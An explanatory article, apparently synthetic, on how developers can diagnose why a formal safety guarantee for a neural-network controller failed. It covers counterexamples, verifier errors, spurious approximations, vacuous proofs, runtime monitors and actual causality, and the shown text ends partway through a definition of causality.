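# Explaining to developers why a formal safety guarantee failed: explanation in the assurance of learning-enabled systems

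## What a formal safety guarantee is and why its failure needs an explanation

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system never enters an unsafe state, given a model of the system and a stated set of assumptions. Engineers want such proofs for machines whose failure can kill people, such as aircraft, cars and medical devices, because testing covers only the situations somebody tried. The proof is harder to get when a neural network controls the machine, because the network's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that someone wrote. When the proof fails, developers usually learn only that it failed, perhaps with one case in which the system becomes unsafe. Research on explaining these failures aims to give developers a reason they can act on.

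### Learning-enabled systems and their specifications

The US National Science Foundation's call for research proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), defined a learning-enabled system as one with embedded machine learning components. The learned component is often the controller, which chooses the system's next action from its current state or sensor readings. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, is a common test case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's 45 small networks. Each takes in five numbers about the aircraft's state and outputs five scores, and the lowest score determines the turn advisory.

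In a closed loop, a controller's action changes the physical state, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write this as x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), where x(t) is the state at step t, π is the controller and f is the physics. A network that passes every check on its own can still cause harm in the loop, where small errors can build up over many steps. Sasaki (2026) notes that one competition, VNN-COMP, concentrates on networks by themselves, while a category of another, ARCH-COMP, deals with networks inside moving systems.

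The specification states precisely what the system must always or never do, for example "stay at least five metres behind the car in front". Some tasks have no such statement. The NASA researcher Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird for a network that sorts pictures of birds. The developer has gigabytes of examples but no definition of one. Controllers are easier to specify because engineers can often define "unsafe" in terms of distances and speeds, which is why most work on formal guarantees for complete systems concerns control.

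### A car that must not reach the edge

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) introduces the subject with a car that moves along a line. The car's position is p metres, and p must stay above zero, as if there were a cliff edge at zero. The controller sets the velocity v directly and with immediate effect, and it can set v again at least every T seconds.

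Between two choices the velocity is constant, so after t seconds the car is at p + tv. Its position is therefore lowest at either the start or the end of the interval. If p and p + Tv are both positive, the car stays clear of the edge until the next choice, when the same argument applies. The condition "p is positive" is an invariant, meaning that once true, it stays true however long the system runs. Prebet and colleagues proved this in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix computation with continuous motion. The proof covers every controller that respects the rule p + Tv > 0, whether a programmer wrote it or a network learned it. For a particular network, it remains to check whether its choice of v satisfies the rule for every positive p.

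The proof guarantees safety only when its assumptions hold. Suppose T is 0.5 seconds and the car is at 2 m. A velocity of −3 m/s satisfies the rule, since after 0.5 seconds the car would be at 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 m. But if the computer stalls and the next choice comes after 0.8 seconds, the car will have reached 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 m and gone over the edge. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that the next choice would come within 0.5 seconds was false.

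Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put this dependence into a formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model, x is the material that went into the design, such as training data, and Ĝ is the guarantee as proved for the model. The real system is w, its environment is e, and G is the guarantee people want for the real system. A stands for the assumptions, and u for the combination of m, x, w and e. If the proof succeeds and the assumptions hold, the real system is safe. If an assumption fails, the formula supports no conclusion about whether the car is safe.

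Researchers do not always state these assumptions well. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Just over half of the labels they gave the assumptions concerned modelling, and 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Explicit assumptions about how neural networks behave were rare. They call the result an "attribution gap", meaning that when a guarantee fails, nobody can tell whether the network was responsible, because nobody wrote down what the network had to do.

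### Proved, refuted, unknown

A verifier is a program that tries to prove the specification or to find a case that breaks it. It can return three verdicts, which the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN reports as "verified", "falsified" and "unknown".

If a network outputs v = −5 m/s at every position and T is still 0.5 seconds, the rule becomes p − 2.5 > 0, which must hold for every positive p. At p = 2 m the left side is −0.5, so the verdict is "falsified" and p = 2 m is the counterexample.

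The verdict "unknown" needs more explaining, since every real network either satisfies the rule or breaks it. Computing a network's behaviour exactly takes too long, so verifiers usually compute an over-approximation, a set that contains everything the system can do and possibly some things it cannot. Suppose a better network outputs v = −p, so that the car slows down as it nears the edge, and a crude verifier checks positions from 2 to 4 m by bounding the two terms of the rule separately. Position is at least 2 and velocity at least −4, so p + 0.5v is at least 2 − 2 = 0. The rule requires a value above 0, so the check is inconclusive, although the true value never drops below 1 in this range. The bound is too low because it combines the position at one end of the range with the velocity at the other.

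Splitting the range solves this. From 2 to 3 m the bound is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and from 3 to 4 m it is 3 − 2 = 1. Both are positive, so the proof is complete. Li and colleagues describe the same cycle of bounding and splitting in alpha-beta-CROWN, which computes tighter bounds and processes tens of thousands of pieces at a time on a graphics processor. If time runs out before every piece is resolved, the verdict is "unknown", even though the network may be safe.

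VNN-COMP awards ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for an unknown or a timeout, and it deducts 150 for a wrong answer. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which won again in 2025, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. Three of the seven tools gave a total of 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that, because of rounding, violated the specification on one machine but satisfied it on another. So it is worth replaying a counterexample before looking for its cause.

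### Counterexample, description and explanation

Three true statements about the failure of the network that always outputs −5 m/s differ a good deal in what a developer can do with them.

The counterexample is that the car goes over the edge at p = 2 m. It proves that something is wrong and gives one place to look.

The description "the check fails whenever p is at most 2.5 m" is useful because it covers all the failing positions, so the developer now knows that 2 m was not special. But it still only describes what happens, without explaining why.

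"Training never punished high speed near the edge" is an explanation because it gives a cause of the failure and suggests what to change.

An explanation can be wrong even when the arithmetic behind the counterexample and the description has been checked. Suppose the developers wired the position sensor badly, so that the network received the same number wherever the car was. It would output the same velocity everywhere, and the counterexample and description would be unchanged, down to the 2.5 m. Yet a harsher penalty for speed near the edge would not help, because the network would have no information about where the edge was. The developer cannot distinguish the two causes from the failing positions alone, and has to look at something else (the training record, the wiring) or change one suspected cause and run the check again.

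People who verify ordinary software and hardware faced this problem long before neural networks. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) notes that model checkers, which examine all possible runs of a system's model, can confirm an error without explaining it in a way a person can understand, and that the failing runs they produce can be enormous. According to *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2021), the engineer then traces the violation to its root cause by hand, which is slow and error-prone, especially for people without training in formal methods.

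What counts as an explanation depends partly on the vocabulary available. *Why does it fail?* (2026) distinguishes explanations that use a domain model from those that don't. Without a domain model, an explanation can only identify the values in the system's own model that make the condition fail, such as p = 2 and v = −5, which together make p + Tv negative. With one, the explanation can be in the application's terms, for instance that the car approaches the edge too fast for its reaction time. Engineers will mostly prefer the second kind, but someone has to build the domain model first.

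The explanation a developer needs also depends on what they want to do. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reproducing a failure from avoiding it, and argues that knowing how to do one does not mean knowing how to do the other. A developer who can make a car crash again by placing three particular obstacles on the track may find that it still crashes when one of them is removed, because another obstacle has the same effect.

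### Who the developers are

The developers are the people who train the network, those who integrate it into a vehicle or aircraft, and those who verify the result. They may work for different companies. Yaacov and colleagues point out that black-box components often come from a third party, in which case the integrator can run the network but cannot inspect its internals or training data.

Each of them would have different questions about the toy car's failure. The person who trained the network would want to know what was missing from the training. An integrator would first ask whether the reaction time of 0.5 seconds is right and whether the position reaches the network intact. The person running the verifier would need to know whether the counterexample is real or spurious, meaning that it exists only in the over-approximation. If it is spurious, the network needs no repair.

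People other than developers also want explanations, and Goodloe argues that one must always ask "explain what and to who". McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, sort the audiences by purpose. An operator, such as a remote pilot, needs an immediate explanation of a single output to decide whether to act on it. Accident investigators need to find out afterwards why the system behaved as it did on a particular occasion, and Goodloe compares what they need to an aircraft's black box. Passengers and drivers need explanations in plain language. Developers want to improve the system, which McDermid and colleagues say requires explanations of both single outputs and the model as a whole.

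Developers also have some advantages over everyone else on that list. They can usually investigate before anything has crashed, rerun the failing case a thousand times with small changes, and alter the system to test a suspected cause. But they need a more precise explanation. A driver may be content to hear that the car braked late because it misjudged a gap, while a developer needs to know why it misjudged the gap. Guidance from the University of York lists four reasons for wanting explanations in assurance: to justify a decision, to correct errors, to improve performance and to discover what influences learning. Three of these mainly concern developers.

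### What an explanation is worth

After the toy example, Prebet and colleagues applied the same method to a more realistic problem, a network that controls a car following another along a single lane and chooses at each step whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. They trained the network in highway-env, a widely available driving simulator, and then used a verifier to find every failing case. After 3.6 hours they had 14,917 regions of failing states. A developer with only this list, which is too long to read through, would hardly know where to begin.

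They then found several possible causes in the simulator. Its cars rarely brake hard, so the network had rarely been exposed to emergency stops. The simulator also gave the network full braking power at all times, although the written specification allows for weaker brakes. The starting positions probably covered only a small part of the range the specification permits. They inferred these possible causes from inspecting the simulator and the crashes, and they present the last as a conjecture, but all three are specific enough to act on.

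The most obvious benefit of these explanations is that they show developers what to fix. In this case, the training traffic had to change, because more training in the same traffic would have given the network more practice at the wrong thing.

The diagnosis also shows which controllers the fault concerns. A fault in the simulator concerns every controller trained in it, including those nobody has verified yet, whereas a fault in one network's weights concerns only that network. Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env in its present form is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers.

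The explanation also shows the developers which other evidence to distrust. The networks had performed flawlessly in their own simulations, but the first one crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when its own brakes were at the weakest permitted level and the car in front braked hard. Once the developers know that the cause lies in the simulated traffic, good results from the same traffic lose most of their value as evidence of safety. If the cause had been a badly wired sensor in the vehicle, the developers could have kept trusting the simulated results, but they would have had reason to doubt the integration tests.

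Finally, an explanation may let a narrower guarantee stand. Such a guarantee needs a region that the closed loop never leaves. With the toy car, the check succeeds above 2.5 m, but the car can drive out of that region. If it starts at 100 m and drives at −5 m/s, it satisfies the rule only until it comes within 2.5 m of the edge, and it reaches the edge after 20 seconds. One way to get a narrower guarantee is to let the network drive above 2.5 m and have a simple rule stop the car below that, so that the condition p + Tv > 0 holds everywhere. The description alone is enough to draw that boundary, but the explanation gives a reason to believe that the boundary will stay where it is. If the training caused the failure, the boundary will stay there until somebody retrains the network, whereas a loose wire might move it at any time.

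Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, show how much work a developer can save when the cause of a failure is known. They start from a barrier certificate, a function which proves that no run of the system crosses into the unsafe region, and then add an obstacle that the proof had not allowed for. Because they know what broke the proof and where, they repair the certificate and controller only near the obstacle and keep the old ones elsewhere. The repair worked in every case across four benchmarks with five new obstacles, within tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases. The setting is favourable, however, because nobody had to search for the cause.

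### Why not just retrain, add a shield or test more?

Goodloe is sceptical that explanation contributes to assurance. He grants that showing developers the inner workings of a network helps them debug it, but "it is not clear how it impacts assurance". He is right that an explanation is not itself proof of safety. NSF also distinguished the two. Its programme would succeed if developers could explain informally why their systems are safe and then back the explanation with rigorous evidence. In practice, the reason for a failure hardly seems to matter if the developer can fix the problem by testing the network more, training it again, or putting a shield around it (a component that replaces or forbids unsafe actions while the system runs).

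More testing is the weakest of the three. Prebet and colleagues trained a second, smaller network and ran it 1,000 times behind a hard-braking car without a crash. The verifier still returned 11,059 failing regions, and simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic. The two results are compatible because a thousand clean runs only support, at 95% confidence, a crash rate below roughly 0.3% for situations drawn in the same way as the tests. The rate could be higher in situations that the tests seldom or never drew.

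That second network is also a test of retraining. Prebet and colleagues used their diagnosis to change the training, making the other cars brake hard at random and drawing most starting positions from the full range in which a crash is avoidable. The network drove far better in tests, but the guarantee still failed. So an explanation good enough to improve a controller may not be good enough to restore the proof. The study also does not settle how much the diagnosis contributed, because the researchers changed the network's size, the length of training and the assumed braking power at the same time, and trained no network without the diagnosis for comparison.

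The shield is the strongest evidence for the objection. Prebet and colleagues derived one from their proof and applied it to the first network, which had crashed 996 times in 1,000, and the crashes fell to zero. Nobody had to know why the network chose badly, because the shield only checks each action against a rule like p + Tv > 0. A developer who has such a rule and a safe action to fall back on should probably use them, whatever else they do.

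But a shield relies on the same model and assumptions as the proof behind it, and some systems have no obvious safe fallback. The shield in the highway study is designed to intervene only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts. The simulated traffic departed from the model so often that the shield would have been inactive in most situations, and the simulator occasionally even produced speeds outside the permitted range. These mismatches were between the model and the simulator and did not involve the network. Before the shield could work, Prebet and colleagues had to find them, decide which mattered for safety, and relax the check that the surroundings match the model accordingly.

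## Deciding which part of the guarantee failed

A check can fail even when the network is not at fault. The guarantee also depends on the verifier, a specification, a model of the physics and assumptions about the environment, and any of these can be wrong. The table lists the possible causes roughly in the order they are worth testing, since some tests take seconds and may end the investigation before anyone examines the training record.

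| Where the fault lies | What the developer sees | Test that separates it from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's code or arithmetic | A counterexample that the network does not reproduce, or two verifiers that disagree | Run the network on the counterexample |
| Verifier's approximation | "Unknown", or a failing run made of sets of states | Look for a single real run inside the sets, then split them and check again |
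| Time limit | A timeout while the bounds are still improving | Allow more time and watch the worst bound |
| Model of the physical system | A run that fails in the model but not in the simulator or vehicle | Replay the same start and commands and compare step by step |
| Environment assumption | A failure that no controller could avoid, in a situation that never occurs | Search for any safe sequence of actions from the same start |
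| Specification | A run that breaks the rule but harms nobody | Show the run to someone who knows the application |
| Learned controller | A real, harmful run that another controller could avoid | Substitute safe actions and rerun |

### Replaying the counterexample

A counterexample for a network on its own is a list of input numbers. The developer runs the network on them and compares the output with the specification. The same test shows which verifier is faulty when two disagree, because one of them must have returned a counterexample, as *DelBugV* (2023) explains. The verifier that reported a proof is faulty if the network violates the specification on that input; otherwise, the verifier that returned the counterexample is faulty.

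*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers changed their rule for borderline counterexamples. Earlier rounds accepted a counterexample that met the specification's limits to within a small tolerance. This loosened the problem, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the loosened one. In 2026 the judges checked inputs against the original limits with no tolerance and recomputed the outputs in one fixed software environment. If the outputs met their limits only to within 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the judges did not use its answer to mark another tool wrong. A developer could reasonably treat such a case as a sign of a thin safety margin rather than a fault to trace.

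Replaying a closed-loop run takes more care because the counterexample consists of a starting state plus everything the model left open, such as how hard the other car brakes and how long each decision takes. The developer has to set all of these in the simulator, or the replay tests a different run. If the crash does not recur, the developer should examine the first step at which the model and the simulator disagree. The highway study found several such mismatches. If the crash does recur, the model and the simulator agree about this run, but a simulator is also a model, and both may be wrong about the vehicle. Mitsch points out in *Formal Artifacts as Explanations for System Correctness in Cyber-Physical Systems* that there is always some gap between a formal model and the true system, however detailed the model is. Measuring that gap requires recorded data from the vehicle.

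### Counterexamples that exist only in the approximation

Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound a calculation, shows where spurious counterexamples come from. It replaces each number with a range and works out the lowest and highest possible result of each operation. If x is between 0 and 1, the bounds it gives for x − x are 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. The specification "x − x is at most 0.5" therefore seems to fail, although x − x is always 0. Reaching 1 would require the first x to be 1 and the second to be 0, which interval arithmetic allows because it does not record that they are the same number.

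Splitting the range of x tightens the bounds on x − x. The bounds are −0.5 and 0.5 both for x between 0 and 0.5 and for x between 0.5 and 1, so two pieces are enough for a proof. Proving that x − x is at most 0.1 would take ten pieces. If the specification were "x − x is at most 0", splitting would never finish, because a piece of width w always gives an upper bound of w. So a crude verifier can fail to distinguish a system that narrowly satisfies its specification from one that violates it.

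Another remedy is to keep the expression as well as its range. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN carries bounds of the form ax + b through the network, and Li and colleagues note that such bounds are exact for linear steps. They would give x − x = 0. The error returns at nonlinear steps, where a straight line can only approximate a curve. In a closed loop, it also builds up over time because the set computed for one time step is the starting point for the next.

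Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement uses the spurious counterexample to determine where to split. Suppose the toy car starts between 2 and 4 m from the edge. A network drives it towards the edge at 2 m/s, but stops it when it is between 1 and 2 m away. The network makes a decision at least every 0.5 seconds, so the car moves at most 1 m between decisions.

1. The verifier groups positions into zones, here "far" (2 m or more) and "near" (less than 2 m). It allows a move between zones if any position in the first zone permits it.
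2. It checks this simplified system and finds a failing run. The car goes from far to near, and from near over the edge, because a car at 0.5 m would drive on.
3. It tries to match the failing run with a real one. A car coming from the far zone enters the near zone between 1 and 2 m, where it stops. No real run continues over the edge, so the counterexample is spurious.
4. It splits the near zone at 1 m, which separates the positions the car can reach from those where it would drive over the edge.
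5. It checks again. The car stops between 1 and 2 m and never enters the zone below 1 m, so the proof succeeds.

The loop ends with a proof, a real counterexample or a timeout. Whether a counterexample is spurious also depends on the specification. If the specification required a safe action at every positive position, 0.5 m would be a real counterexample. It is spurious here only because the car never reaches 0.5 m from its permitted starting positions.

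### Why a failure to certify does not show that a controller is unsafe

Verifiers for closed-loop systems usually check whether an over-approximation of the reachable states includes any unsafe ones. If it includes none, the controller is safe in the model, but if it includes some, the system may still never reach them. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) therefore treat "cannot be certified" and "unsafe" as different findings in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*.

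Better tools will shrink this gap but cannot close it in general. Kresse and colleagues cite a 1995 result by Henzinger and others on hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. It shows that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every such system, whether it ever reaches a given state. This is because such a system can imitate a computer. A continuous quantity can store a whole number n as 1/2ⁿ, so that halving it adds one to n and doubling it subtracts one. Two such quantities and a set of discrete modes are enough to run any program. If the unsafe state is "the program has stopped", an algorithm that always decided reachability would also decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A particular car may still be easy to verify,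 because the result only rules out a method that works for all systems.

A verifier can run out of time even when an answer exists, so a timeout is not evidence that a network is unsafe. Ladner and colleagues report a test on six image classifiers trained specifically to make such proofs possible. Alpha-beta-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties and ran out of time on 2,994 of them, or 5%. For one network the share was 14%.

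A developer facing a timeout can look at the worst remaining bound. If it keeps improving as the pieces get smaller, more time will probably give an answer. If it stalls just short of the threshold, it makes sense to search for a real counterexample in the pieces with the worst bounds. If that search finds nothing, the developer may have to accept a statistical guarantee, which limits the probability of failure but doesn't rule failure out.

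### Controller, specification or environment

If the counterexample is real and the model matches the vehicle, the most useful next step is to test whether any controller could have avoided the failure.

A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If the failing run starts with an obstacle 60 m ahead, a better controller would have stopped in time, so this one is at fault. If the obstacle appears 30 m ahead, every controller would crash, so retraining won't help. Someone then has to find out whether obstacles can appear at 30 m in practice. If they never do, the environment assumption is too loose and should exclude the case. If they do, the specification can't be met at that speed, and the car needs a lower speed limit or better brakes.

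The search must begin at the start of the run. Kresse and colleagues observe that a state can be safe in itself and yet leave no action that keeps the system safe, as when a car is going too fast to brake in time. At 20 m/s and five metres from the obstacle, no action can prevent a collision. A developer who tested only that moment would wrongly clear the controller, because its error occurred seconds earlier.

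Sometimes a guarantee fails because an assumption is missing. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a claim that a bouncing ball starting at height H always stays between the ground and H. The claim is false as first stated, because the ball could be thrown upwards at the start. The ball has no controller, so the fault lies entirely in the missing assumptions. Platzer repairs the claim by assuming that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls downwards and, for simplicity, that the ball loses no speed when it bounces.

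The specification can also be too strict. A rule such as "stay at least five metres behind the car in front" fails in a queue of stationary cars four metres apart. The run is real, but a driver would see nothing wrong with it. A verifier cannot detect this kind of fault, because it can only compare the run with the written rule.

### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

The opposite fault is easier to miss because people seldom investigate a proof that succeeded. The extreme case is a vacuous proof. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If a model's assumptions contradict each other, no run satisfies them, so the verifier can prove any controller safe.

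*On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook et al., 2022) describes two less obvious versions in models of an automated car. The paper uses KeYmaera X to prove faulty controllers safe in both. The car's safety controller either passes on a requested acceleration or brakes. The model assumes that the car always has room to stop before the obstacle, which seems reasonable because no controller could avoid hitting an obstacle that appeared right in front of a moving car.

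In the numerical example, the car stands 1 m from an obstacle. It decides once a second and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the model calculates stopping distances assuming that the car brakes at 3 m/s². The faulty controller only checks that one second of full acceleration would not take the car past the obstacle. The car would travel exactly 1 m, so the controller allows a request to accelerate at 1.8 m/s². One second later, the car has covered 0.9 m and is moving at 1.8 m/s. It needs 1.8²/(2 × 3) = 0.54 m to stop but has only 0.1 m left.

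The proof still succeeds because, in the model, the obstacle always moves out of the car's way. The model assigns the obstacle a new position at every step, subject to the assumption that the car has room to stop. An obstacle that stayed still would break that assumption, so the model excludes this run and keeps only those in which the obstacle moves at least 0.44 m further away.

Selvaraj and colleagues prevent this by tightening the invariant, which originally required only that the car has not passed the obstacle. It now requires that the car has room to stop before the obstacle, so every state it permits also satisfies the environment assumption when the obstacle stays where it is. The faulty controller no longer passes verification with this invariant. A corrected controller also counts the distance needed to stop after accelerating, for a worst-case total of 1 + 2²/(2 × 3) = 1.67 m.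 That is more than 1 m, so the controller brakes, and KeYmaera X proves it safe with the new invariant.

In the other faulty model, the assumptions are so strict that the safety controller never has anything to do. Under them, the component that requests accelerations never requests one that would take the car further than its stopping distance. Selvaraj and colleagues expose this fault by deleting the safety controller and trying the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it never depended on the controller. Checking that the model has at least one safe run would catch contradictory assumptions but not this fault, because the model still has plenty of runs. A developer can do something similar with a neural network by replacing it with a controller that always accelerates. If that controller also passes, the original proof shows very little about the network.

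### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. Most are sound in theory, but their code can still contain mistakes. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools together gave 1,135 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool, which its developer describes as an early implementation, accounted for 955 of them. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and gave one such answer. Vibecheck, a "vibe-coded" verifier, came second with 3,108 problems solved and no recorded errors.

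These counts probably miss some errors. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so a false proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *SoundnessBench* by planting counterexamples. They trained 26 small networks to make a mistake at chosen inputs while resisting the usual search methods everywhere else, producing 206 hidden counterexamples. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must be wrong.

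Three well-known verifiers "proved" properties that were false. On two networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each patch of an image with its mean, alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT each did this for all ten false properties in one of their modes. Zhou and colleagues traced the error to a library that both tools use. It was written for patches that don't overlap, and it returned wrong bounds without a warning when they did. The library's developers have since fixed it. Because verifiers can share a bug in this way, a second verifier is a much better check if it shares no code with the first. The third verifier, a 2023 version of Marabou, failed on other kinds of network for reasons that remain unknown. The competition has also begun to test verifiers on false properties, and Kaulen and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark in which every property has a counterexample.

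Fixing bugs does not remove the errors caused by rounding. Verifiers usually reason about a network with exact real numbers, while the vehicle computes with rounded ones. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. In the usual 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function used inside networks, which never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a verifier that is sound for the exact network can be unsound for the deployed one. All the verifiers they tested failed in this way on networks designed to expose the difference. Such errors are likely to matter less for an ordinary controller with a comfortable margin, but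 the developer should at least replay important cases on the hardware that will run the network.

A longer-term remedy is for verifiers to produce proofs that a much simpler program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a goal for the competition. KeYmaera X already works in a similar way. Mitsch explains that all its reasoning passes through a small core of basic rules, so users need to trust only that core, whereas with a typical reachability tool they must trust all of the code.

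### When the guarantee fails in operation

A system can also pass every check and then misbehave in use. If the proof is sound, some assumption must have failed, and a runtime monitor can help identify which one. ModelPlex, a method implemented in KeYmaera X, derives such monitors from the model the proof is about.

The proof shows that every state the model can reach from a permitted start is safe. To carry this over to the real system, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes, the monitor takes two measured states, one before and one after a step, and checks whether the model could have gone from the first to the second. If so, the second state is covered by the proof. Running the whole model during operation would be slow, so ModelPlex uses the rules of the logic in advance to turn the question into plain arithmetic. For the toy car's controller, Prebet and colleagues give the result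 as

p⁺ = p and p + Tv⁺ > 0 and t⁺ = 0

where the plus sign marks values after the controller has acted and t is the time since its last decision. The middle condition is the rule from the toy car's proof. Each part of the formula points to a different fault. If p + Tv⁺ > 0 fails, the network chose badly. If p⁺ = p fails, the software has altered the position reading, and if t⁺ = 0 fails, it has not reset the clock.

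A further monitor can check whether the car moved as the model predicts and whether the next decision came in time. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) treats these model violations separately from bad decisions by the controller. A monitor can stop a bad decision before it takes effect, but it can only detect a model violation after it has begun. The system can still recover if the fallback acts immediately. In the toy car example, the computer stalled for 0.8 seconds, but the car was still 0.5 m from the edge when the permitted 0.5 seconds ran out. A monitor on separate hardware could have stopped it there.

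A monitor has the same weaknesses as the model it checks against. Selvaraj and colleagues note that with their first faulty model, the monitor would raise the alarm only after the controller had made the fatal decision. Sensor errors also make a monitor less able to detect departures from the model, because it has to check whether any true state consistent with the readings would fit it.

Many assumptions about learned components involve quantities that no sensor measures directly, such as whether a detector has missed an obstacle. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose estimating the probability that each assumption holds. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline while avoiding obstacles. The proof rests on six assumptions:

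- A1: the vehicle's true state is one for which verification succeeded.
- A2: the vehicle moves as the physical model predicts.
- A3: the error in the measured distance to an obstacle is within a known bound.
- A4: so are the errors in the distance and heading to the pipeline.
- A5: the detector misses no obstacle.
- A6: the detector reports no obstacle that is not there.

Assumptions A1, A2 and A4 always matter. A3 and A6 matter only while the detector is reporting an obstacle, and A5 matters only when it reports none. (The formula printed in the paper swaps A5 and A6, which contradicts the paper's explanation.) Leaving out assumptions when they are irrelevant avoids needless alarms.

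The separate estimates help a developer locate the failure. Murky water blurs the sonar image, so confidence in A3, A5 and A6 should fall together, which suggests a problem with the detector. A strong current should lower confidence in A2, which suggests a problem with the physical model. Neither drop in confidence means that an accident is about to happen, because the vehicle may stay safe even when an assumption is broken. The method also requires written assumptions, which are hard to produce for vision networks, though researchers have begun to generate them automatically.

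Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) put the idea into practice in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. They first calibrate each monitor so that when it reports 0.8, the assumption holds about 80% of the time. They then combine the values into one confidence in the guarantee. The simplest way is to multiply them, so 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 give about 0.65. The product is exact only if the assumptions fail independently, which they may not do in murky water. The paper proves limits on the resulting error, including how far the product can overstate the confidence. In tests on an underwater vehicle and on a mountain car, a standard control exercise, the combined value predicted safety violations better than the individual monitors did.

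The approach works only if the verified model covers most of the real system's safe behaviour. If the developers had verified the vehicle only for perfect sensors, the monitor would reject nearly every real run. A constant alarm is therefore more likely to mean that the assumptions were too narrow than that the sea is unusually dangerous.

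## Finding what caused one failing run

In a failing run, a car may pass a dozen obstacles before it hits one, and its log may hold thousands of sensor readings and commands. Once developers know that the failure is real and that a better controller would have avoided it, they need to find out which of these objects and events contributed to it.

The obvious method is to change one thing, run the simulation again and see whether the failure still happens. Lawyers call this the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The test takes little effort and is often all a developer needs. It gives the wrong answer when a run contains two causes and either would have been enough on its own.

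### Two faults that hide each other

Suppose the toy car is 2 m from the edge. The network should output −3 m/s and run again after 0.5 seconds. Instead, it outputs −5 m/s and the computer stalls, so the network next runs after 0.8 seconds. The table gives the car's final position for this start and for one 2.6 m from the edge. A negative number means the car has gone over.

| | Start at 2 m | Start at 2.6 m |
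|---|---|---|
| Both faults | −2.0 m | −1.4 m |
| Only the velocity corrected | −0.4 m | 0.2 m |
| Only the delay corrected | −0.5 m | 0.1 m |
| Both corrected | 0.5 m | 1.1 m |

From 2 m, the car still crashes if only the velocity or only the delay is corrected, so neither fault is a but-for cause. From 2.6 m, correcting either one would have prevented the crash, so both are but-for causes. A developer who tested only the first crash might conclude that both faults were harmless.

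*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) works through the same pair of cases with an example philosophers use, a forest fire involving a lightning strike and an arsonist. If either the lightning or the arson alone would have been enough to burn the forest down, neither is a but-for cause, but the two together form one joint cause. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, one divided by the number of things that have to change together. If the fire needed both, each is a cause in its own right, with responsibility 1.

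By this measure, the toy car's two faults each have responsibility 1/2 when the car starts at 2 m and 1 when it starts at 2.6 m. A value of 1 means that fixing that fault alone would have prevented the failure, while 1/2 means that one other thing would have had to change as well.

### Actual causality

Actual causality is the theory of what caused a particular event, as opposed to general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a situation with variables and equations. The context, u, consists of the values set outside the model, and the equations determine the rest. In the toy car's model M, the final position is p + vt, where t is the time until the next decision.

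An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves all the other equations as they were. Setting v to −3, for instance, changes the final position but has no effect on t. Halpern writes [X ← x]φ for "φ would hold if someone set X to x". On his definition, X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and φ both happened.
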